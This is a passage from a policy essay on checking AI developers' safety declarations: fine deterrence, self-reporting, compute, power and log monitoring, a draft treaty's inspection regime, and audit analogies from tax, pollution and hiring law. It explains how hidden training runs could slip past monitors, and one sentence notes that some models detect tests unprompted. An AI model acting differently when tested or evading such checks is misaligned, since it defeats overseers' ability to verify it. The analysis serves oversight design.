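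An inspector could compare the list with the chips the company owns. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. The developer would divide those hours among training, serving customers, experiments, repairs and idle time, and the inspector would look for hours left unexplained. A secret 30-day run on the whole cluster would use 72 million chip-hours, about 8% of the year, which careful accounts might reveal. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take just over three days, less than 1% of the year, and the developer could easily hide it in an estimate of idle time.

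The state laws don't require developers to list their training runs, so officials have no list to sample from. New York's office could use its rule-making power to require a yearly register of large runs. But the act, as the New York State Senate printed it, gives the office no power to enter a developer's premises, so officials would have to rely on documents to check the register.

### When a fine deters

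A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach

The state penalties are low by this measure. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in all three states.

For scale, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day.

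| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic takes to earn that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 8 minutes, then 23 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 8 minutes, then 23 |
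| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days, if the previous year's turnover matched current sales |

The EU sets its maximum fine as a percentage of the previous financial year's sales, so the maximum lags behind the current sales of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Even so, the European limit is far higher. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000, about half a second of Anthropic's revenue, for each day a registration is missing or false.

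The states' main fines apply only to large frontier developers. None of the three penalty clauses sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident or lies about catastrophic risk.

Legislators originally planned much larger fines. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. An earlier version of New York's act, which still appears in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

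#### What a company gains

A developer that skips a biological test saves the cost of the test and perhaps some time, but it would have earned most of that day's revenue anyway, so revenue is a poor measure of its gain from the breach.

Suppose a new model would add $5 million a day in profit and the promised tests would delay its release by two weeks. The developer gains $70 million by skipping them. If its chance of being caught is 19%, the penalty has to exceed about $365 million to deter it. At New York's rates, the attorney general would have to prove more than 120 separate violations to reach that amount. The European maximum for a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, would be about $2 billion, which could deter the developer even if the chance of being caught were 4%.

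More inspections can partly make up for low fines. Raising the chance of being caught from 19% to 90% would cut the penalty needed for deterrence from $365 million to about $78 million. But no inspection rate makes a $3 million fine outweigh a $70 million gain.

A company risks more than the fine. Customers may leave, its insurer may raise its price, and executives may spend months with lawyers. Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. A state can also use older laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI and asked for any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking away the profit isn't enough by itself, because a company that keeps its gain 81% of the time and hands it back the other 19% still comes out ahead.

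I can't reliably estimate how much a proven lie would damage a developer's reputation, and the damage probably varies a good deal. A bank choosing a model supplier may care a lot, while most people who use a chatbot will never hear of it. Like a fine, reputational damage also depends on somebody finding the breach, and the chance of that is low.

### A lower penalty for owning up

Regulators can reduce the work of detecting violations by giving companies a reason to report themselves. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) analyzed this approach in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A company that has broken a rule will confess if the certain penalty for confessing is slightly lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, which depends on its chance of being caught.

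If a company has a 19% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, staying silent costs it $190,000 on average, so a $185,000 penalty for confessing would be low enough to make confession cheaper. The company still expects to pay almost as much for breaking the rule as before, so deterrence barely changes. The regulator no longer has to investigate companies that confess, and it learns about the problem while there may still be time to fix it.

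The discount for confessing can be too large. If a company that stays silent has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, it pays $500,000 on average. A $100,000 penalty for confessing would then make breaking the rule much cheaper, because a company could plan to break it and then confess.

Exyte reported its own export violations and paid less than 30% of the maximum penalty. By Kaplow and Shavell's logic, assuming Exyte would otherwise have faced the maximum, the reduced penalty preserved deterrence only if officials' chance of discovering the violations themselves was no higher than the share Exyte paid. That seems plausible for sales by a subsidiary in Shanghai.

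The penalty clauses in New York and Illinois tie the fine to the severity of the violation and include no explicit reduction for developers that report their own violations. A developer that realises in March that it should have reported a January incident would give the state proof of a missed deadline by reporting it. The attorneys general could, without any change to the law, publish a policy of seeking lower fines in such cases.

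Undeclared training runs are harder to uncover by offering lower penalties to developers who confess. A developer with almost no chance of being caught has little reason to confess unless the penalty for doing so is also close to zero, which is in effect an amnesty. Regulators therefore need better detection before they rely on this approach.

### What inspectors can examine

#### Chips and buildings

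Inspecting a data centre in person needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and between visits they rely on cameras, satellite images and records of declared material.

American officials already visit foreign chip buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established but invasive method. It also lists video walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs whoever is holding the camera. Walkthroughs are much cheaper than flying someone to Malaysia, and the company can't easily prepare if the auditor decides on the spot which rack to look at.

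Inspectors have a harder time confirming that what they see hasn't been staged, as the warehouse full of replica servers showed. Brundage and colleagues put short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips in AAL-4, their highest level of assurance, which is not yet attainable.

Even an accurate chip count shows only that the chips are present, not whether they were used over the previous month to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

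#### Training records

Inspectors need to know whether anyone altered a training log before they saw it. They can check this with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. If the developer submits the hash of each record as training proceeds, an inspector can later recompute the hash and see whether the record has changed.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that does this automatically. An engineer submits a training job, the platform records and signs hashes during training, and a verifier can check them afterwards. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are much simpler than training a frontier model. A hash also can't show that the original record was true.

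An inspector can test whether a record is true by repeating part of the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model they can't inspect. The company divides the model's layers into blocks, records the numbers passing between blocks at each step, and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer then chooses some layers and steps to check. A protected area of a processor, which the company can't tamper with, repeats that work so the results can be compared with the record.

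A government inspector could use the same method, and the sampling formula also applies within a run. Suppose an inspector divides a run into 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Repeating 44 segments gives a 90% chance of including a false one. For the 90-day run on 100,000 chips, this would occupy the whole cluster for about four days, which is expensive but conceivable. If the developer falsified only one segment, perhaps a short stage of training on dangerous data, repeating 44 segments would have a 4% chance of finding it.

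#### Power and electric current

Two papers from autumn 2026 consider an operator that says it uses its chips only to run existing models for customers (inference) but secretly trains a new one.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from power use, which rises and falls rhythmically because chips training a large model together work in step. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can pick up this pattern. The tracking method analyses five-minute windows and is more likely to detect a run as the windows add up. In the paper's better results, it flagged 68% of hidden runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. In weaker results, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% after a day.

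Watching for longer also produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 1% of five-minute windows would raise at least one false alarm on about 94% of honest days, because a day has 288 windows. The paper therefore proposes separate tests for long periods. One of them raised two false alarms in 2,000 honest day-long runs. However, it requires the inspector to fix the observation time in advance, and it catches fewer hidden runs. Some ordinary workloads also resemble training and trigger the tracker, so an alarm is a reason to ask questions but isn't proof by itself.

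*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check on a single chip. The inspector gets temporary access to the chip and records the current it draws while doing the permitted work. Software learns that pattern and afterwards flags anything different. It needs no examples of cheating, which is useful because an inspector can't anticipate every way to cheat. Training is also harder to hide from this check than from one that looks for signs of training, because the current has to match the declared work. If the original recordings leave out a legitimate type of work, an honest operator will set off alarms, and an operator who corrupts the recordings can cheat later.

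#### The limits of watching known sites

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector capture, hash and timestamp all data going in and out of a data centre. The operator later has to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. If this works, it partly solves the problem of undeclared runs, because one at that data centre would leave unexplained traffic. But the proposal doesn't cover chips in a building the inspector doesn't know about, or address whether the declared work is allowed.

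*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods for international agreements, assesses only whether the methods are technically feasible. It does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or consumer graphics cards. Those omissions are reasonable for an engineering paper, but an official planning to put a meter in a private data centre would face the legal questions from the start.

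### A design for checking research itself

These methods check computing, so they would not reveal that three people had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips. The most complete plan for checking research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing until it is safe to continue, possibly for decades.

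#### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so every new frontier model would be illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must declare each one in advance and give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away.

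Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to file a register of these chips with their locations and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors can then check what the chips are doing using cameras, power and network measurements, operators' declarations and repeated workloads. If inspectors can't get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. This reverses the burden of proof in the state laws, which require officials to prove that something is wrong.

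#### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. A training run of 10^24 operations would take 16 H100 chips about two years, which is slow enough to make cheating impractical. After three years at that rate of improvement, an equally capable model would need a 27th as much computing power, and the same 16 chips could train it in under a month. A limit on computing power would therefore become less effective over time unless research were also limited.

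The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- ways to train across scattered sites or to get around the thresholds
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

A research division would class each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring and would have to make it available for review. Governments would have to prohibit conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

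#### Interviews and embedded auditors

Research leaves less physical evidence than training, so the draft would monitor it mainly through people. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and the scientist's own government could oversee the interview. Officials would track where these scientists work. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

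Scher and colleagues argue that interviewing staff is manageable because the relevant workforce is small. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. If inspectors interviewed 500 of the 5,000 each year and a secret project employed 20 of them, the chance of interviewing at least one member of the project would be about 88%. But discovering the project depends heavily on candour. If each member would reveal it in only 5% of interviews, the chance of discovering it that year would be below 10%.

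The draft therefore gives unusually strong protection to whistleblowers. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and their families, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would limit a protected report, and requires governments to offer asylum. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't cover contractors. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country, though, and a government running a secret project would probably not let its scientists travel.

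#### Challenge inspections

Any member country could request a challenge inspection, an idea borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, if there were credible evidence of dangerous work at an undeclared site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

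The draft addresses undeclared training runs by letting inspectors visit sites that nobody declared. Twenty-four hours is probably too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but it is plenty of time to delete an algorithm.

The approval rule is a more serious weakness. The treaty's council, which would start with only the United States and China, must agree by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The version in *Article X*, on the website of the related book If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority, which would help once the council had more than two members. Under either version, a country could still hold up an inspection because it must approve the inspection team's members.

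### Objections to inspecting research

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Governments would keep files on scientists because of what they know, even if they have done nothing wrong. *Article IX*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, goes further than the paper's because it would monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that the United States already runs extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. The first argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is close and dangerous. The second shows that such powers can exist, but offers little reassurance about how governments use them.

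Privacy matters less for spot checks on companies under existing law. An inspector who reads a developer's test logs learns about the company's conduct, and customers' names are fairly easy to remove from the logs. Training data is harder because it can include health records and private messages. The draft addresses this with supervised access, a log of what inspectors open, and a ban on copying.

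Secrets are harder to protect when the inspector works for a rival, because a Chinese inspector who reads an American laboratory's training code can remember an idea without copying a file. Secrecy also depends on where the inspection takes place. Under *Article VII* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, the treaty's agency repeats declared workloads at its own facility, which would mean sending it the code and data. The later paper says only that the technical body would coordinate the repeats, so they could take place on the company's premises. The draft also lets inspectors treat military and intelligence data centres more gently. Governments would insist on that, but a secret project would be easiest to hide at those sites.

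A domestic regulator faces a milder version of this problem. Its staff may later work for a competitor of the developer they inspected, and a leaked file could be worth far more than the fine for leaking it. The on-site reading and cooling-off periods proposed for auditors would reduce this risk too.

I think the draft is weakest where it separates banned research from permitted research. Suppose a hospital group halves the cost of training a model that reads X-rays, and the same method would halve the cost of training a general chatbot. The purpose is permitted, but under the paper's wording, the method might be banned if the saving is dramatic enough. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* is broader and covers any improvement in how developers build frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient, which would include many ordinary engineering papers. Researchers could ask the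 treaty's research division for a ruling, but they would often need to have the result already in order to describe it.

An inspector can compare the training code with the list of approved methods without judging what the research was for, which avoids much of this argument. But the list applies only to runs above 10^22 operations, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

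The draft's assumptions about AI are also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that running the models of August 2025 did not obviously help much to create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. Developers now use their models for a growing share of AI research. A data centre could declare that it is only running an existing model, pass every check on its power use and traffic, and still be using that model to do banned research. To detect this, an inspector would have to read what the model was working on, including much of what honest users had asked it.

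## How often checks have caught false declarations

An inspector who picks a training run with a false record still has to notice the falsehood. Measuring how often inspectors do so requires independent evidence, such as a second, more careful inspection or a record that the declarer did not write. Few studies have such evidence, and the best of them cover factories and taxpayers, not AI developers.

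### Employers that posted nothing

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

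Auditors report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the women's ratio is 0.9. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the number.

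For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as job seekers would, about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit (5%) and 13 had posted a notice to applicants (3%).

Those figures could reflect mass evasion, but they aren't enough to establish it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement, so two employers could use the same product and only one be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have done the audit without publishing it. The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning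 that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

AI developers also decide for themselves whether the rules cover them, but this is a smaller problem because few companies can afford a training run large enough to be covered, and an official could phone them all. The use of computing power also leaves records, whereas there may be no record of how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

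Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have chosen not to post them. Employers had a financial reason to withhold bad results, since one violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more and a published audit would give the plaintiff evidence. An AI developer with an alarming test result faces the same choice, because publishing it could lead to a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine for hiding it.

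### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published an audit of how well the city had checked compliance over the two years to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies whose bias audits were already listed in publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

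DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the department did not follow its own enforcement workbook or consult New York City's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise needed.

The figure of 17 is also uncertain, because no court has ruled on the potential violations and the city declined to investigate them fully. Some may reflect reasonable disagreement about whether an audit is good enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may even leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published summary discloses it. But even if half of the 17 turned out not to be violations, the city would still have missed most of the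 rest.

#### Reading a low detection rate

The city flagged 1 company in 32, or about 3%. Leaving false alarms aside, that rate is the product of two others:

share of companies flagged = share in breach × share of breaches the checker recognises

Very different situations produce the same result:

| Companies in breach | Breaches the checker recognises | Companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% |
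| 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 53% | 6% | 3% |

The top row describes a city where almost every employer obeys the law and the department misses no violations. The bottom row shows what the state auditors found, assuming that each of the 17 potential violations belonged to a different company and that the city's one finding was among them. The city's figure is consistent with both rows, so it took a recheck of the same companies to find out which was true.

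The department had done little to look for non-compliance when it told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of a widespread problem. It mostly waited for complaints, although the state auditors concluded that the law allows it to start inquiries itself. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and staff told one caller to complain to the employer.

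If a real complaint had the same 25% chance of reaching the department, and the department then recognised a breach 6% of the time, an applicant with a valid complaint would have had about a 1.5% chance of getting a finding. This estimate excludes applicants who never knew that software had scored them.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why it receives so few complaints. Without that research, it will still struggle to tell whether few violations are occurring or complaints are failing to reach it.

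A regulator can estimate how many breaches it misses by having two teams check the same files separately, without waiting for a critical audit. Suppose one team finds 10 breaches, the other finds 20, and 5 are on both lists. The larger team found half of the smaller team's breaches, so it probably catches about half of all breaches. That would put the total at about 40, of which the two teams together have found 25. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some breaches, such as well-forged logs, are hard for any team to spot.

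Counting companies this way would be useless for AI because only a handful are covered. Counting statements could work, since one developer's transparency reports and framework contain hundreds that an auditor can check. Illinois could ask a second auditor to repeat part of the first one's work and compare what each found. But California's first report on critical safety incidents will contain only the equivalent of the table's last column.

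### Scoring companies on their White House pledges

The most systematic attempt to check AI companies' promises covers the voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, paying outsiders who report flaws, and publishing reports on capabilities and safety.

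Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the pledges' own words. They gathered what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each question it answered with enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and question and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the pledges, and vague wording could cause the same problem for anyone auditing a safety framework.

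| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let federal testers examine their models.

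Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right. The commitment has three questions, and no company earned all three points, so even if the other five companies had each earned two, the average would be only 20.8%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which is another case of null compliance. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has understandable reasons not to describe how it monitors its staff for spies.

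Even for high scores, the evidence for each point came from the company's own documents, so the researchers were comparing one declaration with another. OpenAI's score shows that it published material matching 25 of the 30 questions, but outsiders still have to trust that the material is accurate. Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

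The scores date from before any of the state laws took effect, and a company's practices may have changed a lot since then. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on what they had done to keep their commitments, for example six months after making them. The transparency reports that California now requires partly meet this recommendation, but they are still self-declarations. A proper test would compare the published statements with internal logs, which Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to see from 2028.

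### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state pollution board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, as a developer will in Illinois.

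Gujarat's rules had stronger safeguards than Illinois law has. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plant representatives, auditors and officials all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They picked about half of the plants at random for a reform with four parts:

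- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same spot in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

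Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants outside the reform, without warning those plants' auditors. This gave the researchers independent measurements for both groups.

#### What the repeat readings showed

Audit reports under the old system were largely false. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile factory would have cost the auditor around 40,000, so many auditors probably never took the samples.

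Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. About 44% of the readings should therefore have shown a breach, and the auditors reported roughly a third of those. The reform cut false passes by about 80%, so by the same rough calculation, auditors under the reform reported about 86% of the breaches.

| | Plants under the old system | Plants under the reform |
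|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of real breaches that auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Within these firms, readings were also higher and more truthful where the new rules applied, so the reform did not simply attract more honest people.

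About six months after the last audit visit, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The dirtiest plants had cut the most, and they had good reason to, because the board saves its harshest penalties for large breaches. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants. An AI developer with a critical audit report faces much weaker consequences in Illinois.

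Some false reporting continued under the reform. Auditors still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there. Better incentives for auditors also don't affect companies that never hire one, and the reform did not bring in missing reports. About 70% of the plants under the reform filed an audit each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second.

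#### What would transfer to AI

Auditors who read AI developers' test logs face almost the same conflict of interest as auditors who measure smoke. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for administering the law, so it could also collect the audit fee and pass it on to the auditor.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to assign to hundreds of plants. Illinois may have four or five developers and about as many qualified auditors, some of whom will have worked for the developers. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but the auditors and developers would soon all know each other. A state also couldn't run a convincing experiment on so few companies.

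A second reading can check the first only if the thing being measured has not changed much in between. Chimney smoke is steady enough over ten days, and the state had set a numerical limit for it. An inspector could repeat a published benchmark or a biological test if the developer had kept the exact version of the model and the testing software. But a second inspector cannot measure a statement such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", and the developer chose the limit. Each repeat also reveals secrets to another outsider.

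Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. With repeat readings alone, auditors would still hope to be rehired, and with random assignment alone, they would have too little incentive to do the work. Lawmakers who adopted only the cheapest part, probably the flat fee, could not count on the same result.

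In Gujarat, auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. This should worry AI regulators in particular, because a developer can also tidy its records before a scheduled audit, and some models can detect a test without being told.

### Records that somebody else holds

In an experiment on 2007 tax returns, Danish tax officials chose a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, audited half of them thoroughly and deliberately left the other half unaudited. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used the results to compare income that employers, banks and others report to the tax office with income that only the taxpayer reports.

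*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, NBER's summary of the working paper, reports that taxpayers failed to declare between 0.2% and 0.9% of the income that someone else had reported, and about 37% of the income that no one else had reported. The second kind accounted for about 5% of total income but 87% of the evasion that auditors found. The true rate of evasion may be higher, because auditors are unlikely to find cash payments that left no record.

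Overall, Danes evaded tax on only about 2% of their income. Kleven and colleagues attribute this mainly to the records that third parties send in, rather than to honesty. If half of all income had been self-reported, and people had hidden the same 37% of it, they would have hidden close to a fifth of their total income.

The next year, the tax office sent letters to randomly chosen people, warning some that their return had a 50% chance of being audited and others that it would certainly be audited. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties reported, where there was little left to correct.

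#### Which AI declarations have a second record

AI developers' declarations can be sorted in the same way:

| What the developer declares | Who else has a record |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Chip sellers, cloud providers, electricity suppliers |
| Tests by outside evaluators | The evaluators |
| A model's break-in at another organisation | The victim, if it notices |
| Tests by the developer's own staff | Usually nobody |
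| Risks from internal use | Usually nobody |

The quarterly summaries of internal use therefore resemble the Danes' self-reported income, and they are also the filings the public can't see. If officials have time to check only a few statements, the Danish results suggest starting with these summaries. For the statements in the other rows, the second record helps only if the regulator receives it. Danish employers routinely send theirs to the tax authority, but no state AI law requires a cloud provider or an evaluator to send anything.

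New York's office could send a similar warning letter at little cost, telling every registered developer that it will pick one statement from each transparency report and ask for the evidence. Companies might not respond as taxpayers do, though, because a taxpayer must fill in the box for self-employed income, while a developer's lawyers can react to the threat by putting fewer checkable statements in the next report.

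The comparison also has limits that no design would remove. Tax law defines income in detail, but there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Most people know roughly what they earned, while a developer may not know what its model can do, so a second record could show that its declaration was wrong without showing that anyone lied.

#### Figures that stop just short of a limit

The Danish study also shows why regulators should be careful with suspicious patterns. Many taxpayers reported incomes right where the tax on each extra krone jumped from 49% to 62%, but the audits found that the vast majority of them were not evading tax. They had worked less or arranged their affairs legally. In Gujarat, a similar cluster of readings just below the pollution limit was largely invented. Nobody knows why almost all of New York's published hiring audits were above 0.8.

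If several developers announce models trained with about 9 × 10^25 operations, some may have legally stopped training early to stay outside the state laws, and others may have miscounted or lied. The pattern would be a good reason to ask for the invoices.

### When late filers mostly get reminders

Missing declarations are the easiest kind to detect, but clinical trial reporting shows that detecting them isn't enough. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing, partly to stop companies from publishing only their successes.

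In spring 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of the studies past their reporting deadline had no results posted. The agency counted trials of products it regulates that had a connection with the United States, excluding the earliest phase of drug testing and small feasibility studies of devices (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Report Clinical Trial*, 2026).

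The agency responded by messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers to ask for voluntary compliance, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* notes that the messages, sent on 30 March, were an extra step before the formal notices that can lead to fines.

Compliance may have improved since 2020, but the available figures can't establish this because they measure different things. Moran (2020), in *Many sponsors still not publishing clinical data, despite new requirements, study finds*, reported that three years after stricter rules took effect, sponsors had missed the deadline for more than half of trials, and the rate was not improving. That study counted late results, while the FDA's 2026 figure counted only results that were still missing, so a company that posted two years late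 would be counted in the first but not the second.

A count of missing files leaves out incomplete ones. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study of drug trials in the EU's register. The study found that fewer than half of the trials legally required to post results had fully complied on time. Some sponsors had uploaded nothing. Others had uploaded a summary without the number of participants or the main outcome, or had blacked out the data. A check only for whether a file existed would have passed these summaries, and it would also pass a one-paragraph quarterly summary from an AI developer.

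Outsiders also have trouble telling which sponsors are late. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, from FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that monitors American trials, explains that only some registered trials have to report and that sponsors can get extensions of up to two years. ClinicalTrials.gov does not show the exact type of extension, so the tracker treats each one as lasting the full two years and probably counts some late sponsors as on time.

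This counting is possible because sponsors must register a trial before it produces results, which gives the public a list of the results to expect. Without a similar list of AI models or training runs, no outsider could calculate an AI equivalent of the 29.6%.

Regulators could quickly compare the number of summaries they expected with the number they received. If California's law covers the four companies that METR names, and all of them kept to the three-month schedule, the state should have received 12 summaries by now. It could publish both numbers without revealing any secrets. Following up on missing summaries would also be far easier than it is for the FDA, because the state would have four companies to contact instead of more than 2,200 sponsors. The trials suggest that the state should do so early, before years of missed deadlines create a large backlog.

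### How the AI cases came to light

No random check of an AI developer has yet exposed a false statement about safety. The publicly known cases in which an AI company's account was missing, incomplete or disputed came to light in other ways. Several of these cases are allegations or disagreements, not proven breaches.

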